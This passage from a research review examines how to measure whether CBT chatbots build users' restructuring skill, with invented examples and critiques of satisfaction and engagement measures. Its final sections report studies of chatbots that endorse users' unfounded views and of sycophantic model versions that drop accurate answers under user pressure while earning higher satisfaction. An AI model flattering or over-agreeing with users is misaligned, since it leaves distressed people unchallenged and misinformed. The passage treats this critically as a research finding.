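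Their questionnaire also shows why a reuse rate needs a denominator, such as the number of occasions to use the skill. Patients rated how often they used each of 14 skills, from 0 ("never") to 4 ("always"). A patient might choose "occasionally" because she rarely has a distressing thought, or because she has dozens and doesn't use the skill for most of them.

### The generation effect

The best evidence that people remember what they produce better than what they read comes from laboratory experiments. Typically, some participants fill in the missing letters of "ALC-H-L" while others read the complete word, and those who fill it in are more likely to remember it later. Psychologists call this the generation effect. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, put its average size at 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who produced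 the material would do better than about 66% of those who read it.

Two other findings favour elicited reframes. *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning from insight* reports that the effect grows with the delay before the test, so it should be easier to see after a week than at the end of a session. The effect also occurs with longer material. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) combined experiments in which people either produced the contents of a text or read them. Producing them gave an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, which time on task did not explain.

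But a trial comparing two chatbots might find a much smaller effect. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 310 experiments. According to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, that analysis found the effect was about half as large when some people produced the material and others read it as when the same people did both. People who do both may concentrate on the items they have to produce and neglect the others. In most chatbot trials, each person would get only one kind of reframe.

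Researchers need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and almost 400 in each group to detect a difference of 0.2.

The type of task also matters. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* notes that the effect is larger for simple tasks, such as completing words or doing easy sums, and finding an answer to "I am a danger to my patients" is neither simple nor neutral. McCurdy and colleagues add that the size of the effect depends on how tightly the task constrains the answer. A nurse who completes the chatbot's sentence "One error does not make me a ..." produces a word but has little to work out.

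In the laboratory, people who complete "ALC-H-L" correctly end up with the same word as people who read it. But the nurse's own reframe may differ from the one a chatbot would offer, and she might remember hers because it is shorter or mentions her six years on the ward. Better recall of elicited reframes would then be real and useful, but it wouldn't show that producing them caused it.

As with belief ratings, researchers have to include users who never find a reframe, counting them as recalling none. If 80% of users in the questioning group find a reframe and 70% of those remember it a week later, 56% of the whole group remembers one. If everyone in the other group is given a reframe and 60% remember it, that group has higher overall recall, even though users who found their own reframe were more likely to remember it.

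If the nurse saves her reframe in a note and rereads it on her phone whenever the old thought returns, it doesn't matter much whether she could have recited it. A study should count that as unprompted use if she opened the note on her own initiative, but record separately whether she remembered the reframe or looked it up, because the generation effect predicts only an advantage in memory.

### Homework completed and homework done well

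Therapists often ask clients to fill in thought records between sessions, and chatbots can do the same. Homework completion is the share of assigned records that a person fills in. Homework quality is how well they fill them in, for instance whether the evidence columns contain facts and whether the reframe uses those facts to answer the original thought.

Completion and quality can easily diverge. If the nurse fills in all seven records one week but writes "Stay positive" as the reframe in each, her completion is 100% but the quality is poor. If she fills in only two but weighs the evidence carefully in both, she has probably practised more restructuring. A program can easily count completed records, but judging their quality requires raters and a scoring guide, so a study may report only completion.

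Studies often measure homework completion as part of the broader concept of adherence, or how closely patients follow a treatment. Armstrong and colleagues cite studies linking adherence with better mood, better sleep and fewer psychiatric symptoms. These links are hard to interpret because homework may help people recover, but people who are already recovering may also find it easier to do.

Quality may matter as well. Bruijniks and colleagues describe an analysis in which memory support seemed to reduce depression by first improving adherence and then improving how often and how competently patients used CBT skills. On this account, homework helps partly because patients get better at using the skills.

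Accurate application of therapy is a closer measure of homework quality than a count of worksheets, but studies of it have had mixed results. In Gumport and colleagues' 2018 study, patients who reported applying the therapy midway through treatment had 2.6 times higher odds of their depression score falling by at least half. In Gumport and colleagues' 2015 study, applying a lesson did not predict lower depression a week later. The studies had 48 and 20 participants respectively, too few to settle the question, and a week may be too short for homework to affect depression.

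### When the chatbot fills in the record

A paper worksheet that a client fills in alone shows her therapist what she can do. The therapist loses that information when a chatbot suggests evidence or writes the reframe. Suppose two nurses use therapy chatbots, and each has seven records to complete in a week. One uses a chatbot that only asks questions, and she completes three records, writing all three reframes herself. The other completes all seven by accepting the reframes her chatbot writes. Her completion rate is 100%, compared with 43% for the first nurse, even though she wrote none of the reframes herself.

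Quality scores could be just as misleading, because raters would be judging the chatbot's writing. The records might improve from week to week because the chatbot has learned more about the nurse, while her ability stays the same. The reuse rate has the same problem if the chatbot copies an old reframe into a new record before she thinks of it.

Researchers can log who wrote each column and when, then apply the coding rules for the source of a reframe to every record. The log would show, for example, that the nurse listed the evidence herself but accepted the chatbot's conclusion. It couldn't show what she would have written without a suggestion. To find that out, researchers could turn off the chatbot's help for a random third of the records in both groups and score only those.

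## Scales and tests of restructuring skill

A thought record that the nurse completes while the chatbot's help is off is some evidence of her skill. But it is hard to compare with other people's records, because her thought that week may have been easier to answer than theirs. For a fair comparison, researchers can give everyone the same questionnaire or test. They have to choose carefully, since a chatbot could raise scores on some measures without teaching the user anything.

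### Knowing the steps, reporting them and performing them

The nurse knows the steps of restructuring if she can explain what goes in each column of a thought record. She reports using them if she agrees on a questionnaire that she weighed the evidence for her negative thoughts last week. She performs them if she takes a distressing thought she has never worked on and reaches a balanced one by herself. Skill acquisition means getting better at restructuring new thoughts without help, so only a test of performance measures it directly.

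People can know the steps of restructuring and still be unable to carry them out. Someone who is naturally fair to herself may answer a new distressing thought well without having heard of a thought record. *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)* (Bruijniks, Frank and colleagues, 2023), the protocol for a German trial, describes skill as starting with information and becoming more automatic through repeated practice.

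An earlier experiment supports the distinction. Bruijniks, Los and Huibers, in *Direct effects of cognitive therapy skill acquisition on cognitive therapy skill use*, randomly assigned 27 people with depressive symptoms to training in cognitive therapy skills and 25 to learning about theories of automatic thinking. The training led to better skills, as measured by the SKILT protocol. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people need more than an explanation of how negative thoughts work to build these skills.

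A chatbot study could use any of these four published instruments. The first two test performance, and the other two rely on self-report.

| Instrument | What the person does | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of Responding | Describes what she would think and do in set scenarios | Helpful responses minus unhelpful ones, plus a quality rating from 1 to 7 |
| Reappraisal Inventiveness Test | Thinks of as many ways as she can to see a situation differently | Number of different reappraisals, and number of different kinds |
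| Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale, self-report | Rates 29 statements about the past two weeks | 1 to 7 for each statement |
| Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy Skills Questionnaire | Reports on her own CBT skills | Separate scores for cognitive restructuring and behavioural activation |

### One answer on Ways of Responding

In Ways of Responding, each scenario includes negative thoughts a person might have in that situation. People describe in their own words what else they would think and do. The full test has six scenarios (Adler, Strunk and Fazio, 2014, *What Changes in Cognitive Therapy for Depression?*). Coders split each answer into thought units and classify each unit as a positive or negative way of coping. The score is the number of positive units minus the number of negative ones. In the SKILT trial, coders choose from 25 categories and also rate the whole answer from 1 to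 7 for how well it would improve the person's mood or meet her needs.

Suppose the nurse gets this invented scenario: "You text a close friend to suggest dinner. Two days later she hasn't replied, and you think, 'She's tired of me.'" She writes:

"She always takes ages to reply. Her daughter has just started school, so she's probably busy. I did cancel on her last month. People do get fed up with me. I'd ring her at the weekend and ask how school is going."

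A coder might score it like this, using simplified codes.

| Thought unit | Code |
|---|---|
| She always takes ages to reply | Positive: evidence against the thought |
| Her daughter has just started school, so she's probably busy | Positive: another explanation |
| I did cancel on her last month | Unclear |
| People do get fed up with me | Negative: sweeping self-criticism |
| I'd ring her at the weekend and ask how school is going | Positive: a useful next step |

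Without the unclear unit, the cancelled dinner, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. One coder might raise it to 3 by counting the dinner as honest evidence for the thought, which any good thought record includes. Another might see self-blame and lower the score to 1. The SKILT protocol reports reliability between 0.91 and 0.98 for the test, so trained coders seem to handle such cases consistently.

Subtracting negative units from positive ones can hide which count has changed. If the nurse gave three positive and four negative units before using a chatbot, her score was −1. If she now gives three positive and one negative, it is 2. She has gained three points without thinking of an additional helpful response, perhaps because she is less depressed and has fewer gloomy thoughts. Adler and colleagues similarly suggest that scores may improve because patients' underlying beliefs have changed and they have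 fewer negative thoughts to cope with. Researchers should therefore report the positive and negative counts separately.

Longer answers can also inflate the score. Someone who writes six positive and two negative units scores 4, twice as much as someone who writes three and one, although the ratio is the same. This could matter in a chatbot study if users start writing at length as the chatbot does. The quality rating reduces the problem somewhat, since a coder can give a short, apt answer a 6 and a rambling one a 3.

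Users may also pick up the chatbot's phrases. A nurse who has read many supplied reframes might write "I may be judging myself by a single event" in every scenario, and coders could count it as positive each time. Coders should check whether the rest of her answer uses details of the scenario, as the nurse did when she mentioned her friend's daughter.

Researchers also need to check which version of the "Ways of Responding" test a study used. The trial protocol *Comparative effectiveness of cognitive and dynamic therapies for major depressive disorder* describes a 65-item self-report version, in which people rate their coping skills instead of writing answers. A study that used this version could report an improvement on "Ways of Responding" without having tested anyone's performance.

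### Counting different reappraisals

The Reappraisal Inventiveness Test measures how many alternative interpretations of a situation a person can come up with. Each item is a short description, with a photograph, of someone deliberately or carelessly causing harm. The person imagines it happening to her and has three minutes to think of as many interpretations as she can that would make her less angry. Her fluency score is the number of different reappraisals, and her flexibility score is the number of different kinds.

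In *The capacity for generating cognitive reappraisals is reflected in asymmetric activation* (2016), Papousek, Weiss and colleagues gave the four original items and four new ones to 78 female students. For each original item, the students produced an average of 4.5 reappraisals (fluency) of about three kinds (flexibility). Two raters agreed closely on both scores. But the scores had a correlation of 0.87, so reporting both adds little to reporting one.

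Papousek and colleagues call this a test of maximum performance, meaning that it measures what people can do at their best rather than what they usually do. The nurse might produce five alternatives in a quiet room and none after a bad night shift, so a test like this can't replace the reuse rate.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean balanced thinking either. *Reappraisal inventiveness* (Perchtold, Fink and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of reappraisal that raters recognise: finding something positive, looking for ways to reduce the harm, playing down the harm or the other person's fault, and planning revenge. Revenge plans count towards fluency because they are a different way of seeing the situation, but they would rarely make a good reframe.

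For the nurse's charting error, one person might quickly think of "Everyone makes mistakes", "Those charts all look the same", "It will be a funny story one day" and "The patient was fine", but believe none of them enough to feel better. Another might think only of the handover check and find it convincing. The first person would score 4 for fluency and the second would score 1. A chatbot study could ask people to rate how much they believe each alternative, and count only those rated above a set level. It would also need new items about guilt or failure, because the original ones are about anger at someone else.

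### Questionnaires about skill

Questionnaires take much less work, because nobody has to code the answers. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* (Bruijniks, Bosmans and colleagues, 2015) describes the self-report version of the Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale, which patients answer from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Adding up the ratings would give a total between 29 and 203.

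Some items in *Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale Self Report (CCTS-SR) Item Descriptions* are about restructuring, such as one on evaluating negative thoughts "by considering just the facts", but another is about breaking a challenge down and working on it step by step. A participant who became better organised could rate that second item higher and raise their total without getting better at answering distressing thoughts. A study of reframes should therefore score the restructuring items separately. The *Healthy Campus Trial*, a trial of a CBT app for students, measured restructuring with just six items from the scale, each rated from 0 to 3.

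Bruijniks, Bosmans and colleagues also planned for therapists to complete a nine-item version about a patient's ability, independence and frequency of use, and for independent raters to score session recordings on a separate 15-item scale. The therapist's rating of independence comes close to what a chatbot study needs, but many chatbot users have no therapist to provide it.

The Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy Skills Questionnaire has one subscale for cognitive restructuring and one for behavioural activation (planning and doing rewarding activities). If a chatbot teaches only restructuring but a user's scores rise equally on both subscales, something other than the teaching is probably affecting her answers.

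### Whether the scores predict recovery

If restructuring skill helps people recover, those who gain more of it should tend to improve more. Adler and colleagues used Ways of Responding to test 44 patients with depression before and after 16 weeks of cognitive therapy, and those whose scores rose more had larger reductions in symptoms. The researchers also cite a 2001 study by Barber and DeRubeis that found a similar result, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two changes.

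But both changes took place over the same weeks, so gains in skill may have reduced depression, or feeling better may have made the test easier. Of the 67 people who started treatment in Adler's study, 23 dropped out and were excluded from the main analyses. Adler and colleagues also cite a study in which scores improved across cognitive and dynamic therapies combined. Dynamic therapists don't usually teach thought records, so better scores may not come from training in restructuring.

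Webb, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Versus Behavioral Skills in CBT for Depressed Adolescents*, addressed the problem of timing by testing whether skill in one session predicted symptoms at the next. They followed 33 girls aged 13 to 18 through 12 weeks of CBT. At five sessions, each girl and her therapist rated the girl's skills on an eight-item questionnaire called Skills of Cognitive Therapy, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always or when needed"). Five items covered cognitive skills, such as weighing evidence and looking for other explanations, and two covered behavioural skills.

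When a girl's behavioural skills were above her own average, she tended to have fewer depressive symptoms at the next session, whether she or her therapist had rated the skills. Her cognitive skills did not predict later symptoms. Comparing each girl with herself rules out stable differences between girls as an explanation, but not things that change from week to week, such as a holiday that gave her more energy for activities and a better mood.

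The finding casts doubt on the assumption that better restructuring explains recovery, but it comes from a small sample, and the behavioural items overlap with restructuring. One item covered setting up behavioural experiments, in which a person acts to test a belief. If the nurse asks a colleague to double-check her charts to find out how many errors she makes, she is using a behavioural skill to examine the thought that she is a danger to her patients.

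The ratings may also be flawed. The girls' ratings correlated with their therapists' at only 0.20 to 0.38. Between 61% and 66% of the variation in the girls' ratings came from changes in the same girl from session to session. A learned ability shouldn't usually vary that much, so the questionnaire may have measured mainly how often the girls had needed the skills that week.

The same questionnaire has performed better in adults. In *Does Symptom Linkage Density Predict Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy for Recurrent Depression?*, patients' and therapists' ratings on it predicted how well patients responded to cognitive therapy.

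A larger and more recent study found no such link. In *Cognitive-behavioural therapy skill acquisition*, Hetrick, Berk and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial that offered 153 people aged 15 to 25 with depression up to 12 weekly sessions of CBT, along with either the antidepressant fluoxetine or a placebo. Participants completed the Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy Skills Questionnaire at the start and after four, eight and 12 weeks. The researchers then grouped people whose scores changed in similar ways over time.

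The three groups looked like this on the behavioural activation subscale, where scores ranged from 7 to 35.

| Group | Share of participants | Average at the start | Average at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, stable | 48.7% | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Moderate, improving | 41.5% | 19.4 | 22.4 |
| High, improving | 9.8% | 22.9 | 31.6 |

The young people also fell into three groups by restructuring score. Depression and suicidal thoughts decreased in all three, at rates that did not differ significantly. Hetrick and colleagues suggest that young people may recover without mastering the skills, and that other parts of therapy, such as the relationship with the therapist, may matter more.

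That may be so, but the high group had only about 15 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. The measure was again self-report. Everyone was offered CBT, and about half also took fluoxetine, so many people could have improved for reasons unrelated to skill.

Twelve weeks may also be too early to see the benefit. Therapists teach skills partly because the skills may help prevent another episode of depression after therapy ends. A person could recover with a therapist's support but learn few skills, and not discover this until she next becomes depressed. A chatbot study therefore can't use a fall in depression as a measure of skill, or assume that a gain in skill has already reduced depression.

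### The SKILT trial

Deliberately changing patients' skill is a stronger way to find out what it does. The SKILT researchers planned to randomly assign 150 adults with depression to one of three procedures, each with three weekly 45-minute sessions. In the control procedure, therapists and patients explore how the patients' thoughts and behaviour relate to their mood, but therapists must not help patients evaluate the thoughts or plan activities. In the skills procedure, they pick a skill from a list and discuss how the patient could use it in situations from their own life. In the third procedure, patients also imagine, as vividly as possible, using the skill and enjoying the benefits.

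All the therapists deliver all three procedures, and every patient works on thoughts and behaviours that she and the therapist identified beforehand. If the skills group did better, kinder therapists or more time with them would be unlikely to explain the difference. Patients complete three Ways of Responding scenarios before the sessions and three different ones a week afterwards, so they can't improve by remembering their earlier answers.

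A chatbot study could copy much of this, but SKILT won't show whether questions or supplied reframes teach more. The therapist and patient work out together how to apply a skill, and the list covers behavioural activation as well as restructuring. The trial is also too small to detect small differences between the procedures.

The trial had 53 participants by November 2023, according to *Geavanceerde mediatieanalyses en experimentele designs* (Bruijniks, 2023), a set of slides on methods for studying how therapy works. In April 2026, its leader's staff page, Utrecht University's *Dr. Sanne Bruijniks*, listed only the protocol from the trial. The publication list of her collaborators at the University of Freiburg had no results from it in February 2026. The trial's findings on the link between training and skill in people diagnosed with depression therefore appear to be unpublished.

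### Taking credit for the chatbot's work

Self-report is a particular problem when a chatbot has been helping, because a rating can reflect what the person and the chatbot did together. One item on the Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale begins "I examined evidence from my past or present". A nurse who spent a fortnight reading evidence that her chatbot had picked out could honestly give this a 7 because she did examine the evidence, though she may not know how to find it herself.

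A fluent chatbot may make this worse. If the nurse types a few upset lines and the chatbot replies a moment later with a clear, balanced thought, restructuring may seem easy, and she may conclude that she has learned how to do it. The nurse whose chatbot only asks questions has to struggle for her answer and knows how hard it was, so she could rate her own skill lower even if she has learned more.

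Learning can also make people judge themselves more strictly. Before using a chatbot, the nurse might rate her ability to weigh evidence at 5 because she thinks of herself as sensible. After two weeks of practice, she understands the task better and notices how often she overlooks evidence in her favour, so she lowers her rating to 4.

As with belief ratings, people may give the answers they think are wanted. Adler and colleagues suspect that some patients who have finished therapy endorse the beliefs their therapist considers healthy without fully holding them. People who have used a CBT chatbot will likewise know they are supposed to look for evidence.

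Researchers could reword the items, for example by adding "on your own, without the chatbot" to a question about how often the nurse examined evidence. This would help show whether she or the chatbot did the work, but she would still be judging the quality of her own reasoning.

### Testing people with the chatbot switched off

A better solution is to give people new scenarios without a chatbot. The invented results below are for two nurses. Coders who don't know which chatbot each nurse used rated both of them from 1 to 7.

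| | Alone, before | With the chatbot | Her own rating of her skill | Alone, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks questions | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Chatbot supplies reframes | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

While using the chatbot, the nurse who receives supplied reframes scores one point higher than the other nurse and also rates her own skill higher. Without it, her score returns to its starting level, while the other nurse has gained two points. Real results could be the reverse, but we can't tell from the middle columns which nurse has learned more.

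Studies that measure performance only while people have AI help have the same limitation. Freise and Moritz, for instance, found that people performed better with ChatGPT, but their study doesn't show how well those people would have done after losing access to it.

The choice of scenario affects what the test measures. The nurse can adapt her saved reframe to a scenario about another charting error, which is a form of reuse, but she has to write a new one if the scenario is about a friend who hasn't replied. A study could include one of each, along with a distressing thought of her own that she has never discussed with the chatbot. Her own thought would be more realistic, but it could be harder or easier to reframe than other participants' thoughts, so the set scenarios should provide the main score.

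The scenarios used before and after also have to be equally difficult. If the later ones are easier by one point, participants will seem to have learned something even if they haven't. Researchers can deal with this by dividing the scenarios into two sets, A and B, and giving half of each group set A first and the other half set B first.

Researchers also have to decide how much help the test should give. If the nurse gets a blank box instead of the seven headings of a thought record, she has to remember the steps as well as carry them out. They could start with the blank box and then show the headings for a different scenario. A nurse who does badly with the box but well with the headings may need a worksheet more than further practice at weighing evidence.

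Even with the study's chatbot switched off, someone taking the test at home could paste the scenario into ChatGPT and copy the answer. Asking participants to speak their answers during a video call would make this harder, but it would cost more and embarrass some of them. The test should also be on a different day from the last chatbot session, so that tiredness from answering questions doesn't lower one group's scores.

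Some digital studies have partly measured restructuring skill. In *Quality of engagement with in-the-moment digital CBT during periods of distress*, coders rated exercises that people with suicidal thoughts completed in a CBT app. They scored two main parts of each exercise from 0 to 2 for relevance and completeness, then averaged the two scores. This measures performance, but only while the app was guiding people through the exercise.

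App trials that report on skills have had modest results. In *Assessing the Efficacy of the INTELLECT Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Mobile App*, Japanese employees who used a self-guided app improved more than a waiting-list group in self-monitoring, but the results only partly supported the prediction that they would gain CBT skills. Self-monitoring helps people notice their thoughts, which is useful but comes before restructuring them. In *Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention*, a trial among university students, those who received a given component of the programme had gained no more of the relevant skill after 52 weeks than those who did not.

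The main chatbot studies in earlier sections leave the question open. Sharma and colleagues relied on users' ratings of their own learning, and Menzel and colleagues mainly measured distress. Sharma's team could have asked users to reframe a new thought at the end, without showing them suggestions. But most participants left before the final survey, and a writing task would probably have driven away more. Paying a random sample of users to complete the test, including some who had stopped using the tool, would give a more trustworthy answer than adding it to the survey for everyone.

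## Satisfaction, alliance and engagement as stand-ins

Testing people without the chatbot takes time and money, and many of them leave before the test. It is much easier to ask whether they liked the chatbot or count how often they opened it, so researchers use satisfaction and engagement as stand-ins for the outcome they care about. Some studies also use the working alliance this way, which covers how far the user and the chatbot agree on goals and tasks, and how strong the bond between them is.

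A stand-in can help us choose between two chatbots only if it ranks them in the same order as the outcome it replaces. If the chatbot that asks questions teaches more restructuring skill than the one that supplies reframes, it should also get the higher satisfaction score. Showing that satisfied users learn more than dissatisfied ones isn't enough. In the invented results below, each chatbot has 100 users, and the gains are in points on a skill test, scored from 1 to 7, that users took alone.

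| | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Average gain, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks questions | 50 people, gain of 2.0 | 50 people, gain of 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot supplies reframes | 80 people, gain of 1.0 | 20 people, gain of 0.5 | 0.9 |

With each chatbot, satisfied users learned more than dissatisfied ones. Across all 200 people, the average gain was 1.4 points for satisfied users and 0.9 for dissatisfied users. Yet the chatbot that satisfied 80% of its users taught them less than the one that satisfied 50%. Satisfaction may depend on how well the conversation went when people use the same chatbot, but differences in satisfaction between chatbots also depend on how much work each one requires.

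To test properly whether satisfaction can stand in for skill, researchers need a series of trials that measured both. They can then see how often the chatbot with higher satisfaction scores also taught users more. A single trial of two chatbots provides only one such comparison, however many people take part.

The choice of comparison also affects how impressive a rating looks. Users rated their likelihood of recommending Menzel and colleagues' break-up chatbot at 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 for surveys alone, but most chatbots would probably score higher than a survey. Bui and colleagues compared two kinds of writing help. People found suggested words more usable than questions, but questions scored higher on one measure of ownership.

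### Filmed therapy and a chatbot in Seoul

People's preferences between questions and direct answers vary. Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018), in *Perceptions of Socratic and non-Socratic presentation of information in cognitive behaviour therapy*, showed 144 lay observers two filmed simulations of therapy, one Socratic and one didactic. The observers rated the Socratic therapist's questions as more helpful and the therapist as more supportive of the client's autonomy. They also preferred the Socratic version overall and thought it would make them more likely to carry out therapy tasks.

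The differences in helpfulness and preference remained after the researchers adjusted for possible confounders. Observers' impressions of the alliance and of the therapist's empathy statistically explained at least part of the differences in autonomy and engagement. So a warm, attentive manner may have been part of what the observers liked about the questions.

*LLM-based chatbots for academic stress counseling* (2026), a study from Seoul, found the reverse with 44 students. The didactic chatbot reduced their stress significantly more than the Socratic one and built a stronger alliance. In interviews, students said the Socratic chatbot was less helpful and gave them less clarity, insight and comfort.

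One possible reason is that Heiniger's observers only had to watch, whereas the students had to come up with answers while stressed. The students might have judged the same questions more kindly if they had watched them on film.

Students may also expect different things from a chatbot than from a person. A client may take it as a sign of interest when a therapist asks what the evidence is, but a user may suspect that a chatbot asking the same question could have just given the answer, as chatbots usually do.

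The questions may also have differed in quality. Researchers who film a demonstration can choose good questions in advance and make sure they lead to something useful. A chatbot has to generate its questions during the conversation, and it may ask for something the user has already said. The topic could matter too, since a student with three deadlines in one week may need a plan more than a new way of looking at them.

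Researchers could test some of these explanations by showing the Seoul conversations to a new group of observers. If the observers preferred the Socratic chatbot, the effort of answering would be a likely reason the students disliked it. If they preferred the didactic one, the students more likely disliked the questions themselves or being asked them by a chatbot. Telling half the observers that the replies came from a human counsellor would help separate those last two explanations.

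The mix of users could also reverse a ranking based on alliance scores. *Tailored Virtual Agent Guidance for Stress Management* (You, Kim and Seo, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, compared directive with non-directive guidance from a virtual agent. Stress reduction did not differ significantly between the two. People with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and expressing their feelings, reported a better alliance with the directive agent, while the others reported a better alliance with the non-directive one, particularly on tasks and goals.

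Suppose the directive agent leads by two points among people with alexithymia and trails by one point among everyone else. It will then have the higher average whenever more than a third of the participants have alexithymia. Two teams could test the same chatbots and reach opposite conclusions because one recruited a larger share of people with alexithymia.

We can't learn from the Seoul and film studies which style teaches more. The abstract of *LLM-based chatbots for academic stress counseling* reports stress, alliance and interviews, but no measure of skill or reuse, and Heiniger's observers received no therapy. But the two studies rank the styles in opposite orders, so at least one ranking would predict learning wrongly, unless the better style for learning also differs between human therapists and chatbots.

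Harrison and colleagues found that asking questions had no significant advantage over giving direct information, so observers may also like questions more than their effect on belief justifies.

### The user who stopped needing the app

Most users of Socrates 2.0 liked it, although it works mainly by asking questions. The tool uses three GPT-4o agents. One talks to the user, another suggests improvements to the conversation, and a third estimates whether the user's belief is changing. The user sees only what the first one writes.

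In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held (2025) gave 61 adults unlimited access to the tool for four weeks. They used it 6.7 times on average, with about ten exchanges per conversation. Afterwards, 85% were satisfied with it and 87% said they would use it again. Their average alliance scores for tasks, goals and bond were between 13.7 and 14.2 on scales from 4 to 20, a little above the midpoint of 12.

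Symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder fell by 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. The depression score fell from 4.02 to 3.13 on a 0–12 scale. This is encouraging, but the study had no control group. Participants had also volunteered for a study of an online mental health tool, so they were more likely than most people to enjoy one. Held reports no test of restructuring skill and no belief ratings, even though one of the hidden agents tracked belief.

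The most common complaint was repetition. One person said the tool "kept asking me questions on my questions" instead of giving straight answers. Held suggests that some repetition is part of Socratic dialogue, and that some of these users wanted advice.

A repeated question can be tedious but useful. If the chatbot asks the nurse for evidence every time she brings a new thought, she may learn to ask herself. Asking again right after she has given the evidence is just a mistake, one that an earlier version of Socrates sometimes made. Users could make the same complaint about both in a survey, so researchers would have to check the transcripts to tell which happened.

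Another participant had started to apply what the app taught and no longer felt a need to open it, because "this is what it's going to tell me anyway". This person could predict the next step and take it alone, which is what CBT is supposed to achieve. A usage log would show only that they had stopped opening the app, as it would for someone who got bored.

The table below describes three invented nurses with identical usage logs. Each opened a chatbot four times in the first week, twice in the second, once in the third and never in the fourth.

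| | Returns of the old thought in week four | Times she answered it herself | Skill alone, before and after (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got bored | 5 | 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Learned the questions | 5 | 4 | 3, then 5 |
| Moved to a calmer ward | 0 | Not applicable | 3, then 3 |

Falling engagement means the chatbot has failed the first nurse and succeeded with the second, but it has little to do with the chatbot for the third. To tell these cases apart, a study has to contact people who have stopped using the chatbot and ask whether the old thought still returns and what they do about it. It should also give them an unfamiliar scenario to work on alone.

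The unfamiliar scenario matters even for a participant who could predict the app's response, because they may have learned only its usual reply to one particular worry.

Researchers can also ask people why they left. Held interviewed every participant, and this user gave the explanation in the interview. But people who quit out of boredom may politely say they no longer needed the chatbot, so researchers need to check their answers against the test.

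High engagement is just as ambiguous. A nurse who opens the chatbot every time the old thought returns may be practising, or she may have found that she can't answer the thought without it. Waltman's experience of therapists who have to give the same answer every week suggests that supplied reframes could keep people coming back because they haven't learned to answer the thought themselves.

### What a message count leaves out

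Some studies measure engagement within a conversation by counting messages. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three therapy chatbots for eight days. One moved through set stages and remembered earlier conversations. Another had the same therapy content but no enforced stages, and the third was GPT-4o with minimal instructions.

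| | Staged chatbot | Same content, no stages | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages per person | 20.9 | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| Average length in characters | 230 | 409 | 635 |
| Chatbot text per person, in characters | about 4,800 | about 6,000 | about 6,200 |
| User satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |

The staged chatbot sent more than twice as many messages per person as the one with minimal instructions, but its messages were so short that it wrote the least text per person (the product of the first two rows). Whether its users rank as the most or the least engaged therefore depends on whether researchers count messages or text.

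Short turns may still be an advantage. Users found the staged chatbot significantly more natural, and a chatbot that writes less leaves the user more room to contribute. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three chatbots, though with about 22 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. Elahimanesh and colleagues did not assess clinical outcomes, so we can't tell which of these measures, if any, could be used to identify the most helpful chatbot.

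### Helpful replies that agree too much

People also have trouble seeing some of what distinguishes a good reply from a bad one. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other models then scored how much each reply soothed the person, offered a different view of the situation, and endorsed the person's own view.

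The "friend" and the "therapist" were both more soothing than the model without instructions. But the therapist offered more reframing and less endorsement, while the friend did the opposite. The gap between the two was about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure.

When 94 members of the public rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the friend scored 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, which is practically the same. When asked to look for endorsement, most of them missed it in 12 of the 30 cases where two clinically trained raters had both found it. Thirty cases is a small number, the two trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, and the public was judging replies to other people's problems. Even so, similar helpfulness ratings are poor evidence that two chatbots treat an old thought in the same way.

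The chatbot may be right to endorse the nurse's claim that her ward was dangerously short of staff that night. But it may also endorse her claim that the day nurse corrected the chart to make her look bad, even though she doesn't know the day nurse's motive. She may find that reply comforting and rate it highly, but it gives her no reason to examine the thought.

A chatbot that resists agreeing with users can get lower ratings from them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two "sycophantic" versions were told to validate the user to different degrees, and a baseline had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the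 most sycophantic version.

About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. Someone predicting email quality from satisfaction would have expected the objective version's users to write worse emails. Because the chatbots weren't allowed to write or rewrite the emails, the email task is a closer parallel to an elicited reframe than most writing studies are.

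### When ratings become a training signal

Satisfaction ratings can lead a researcher to choose the worse of two chatbots. They can do more harm when developers use them to train a chatbot, because training changes what the chatbot does.

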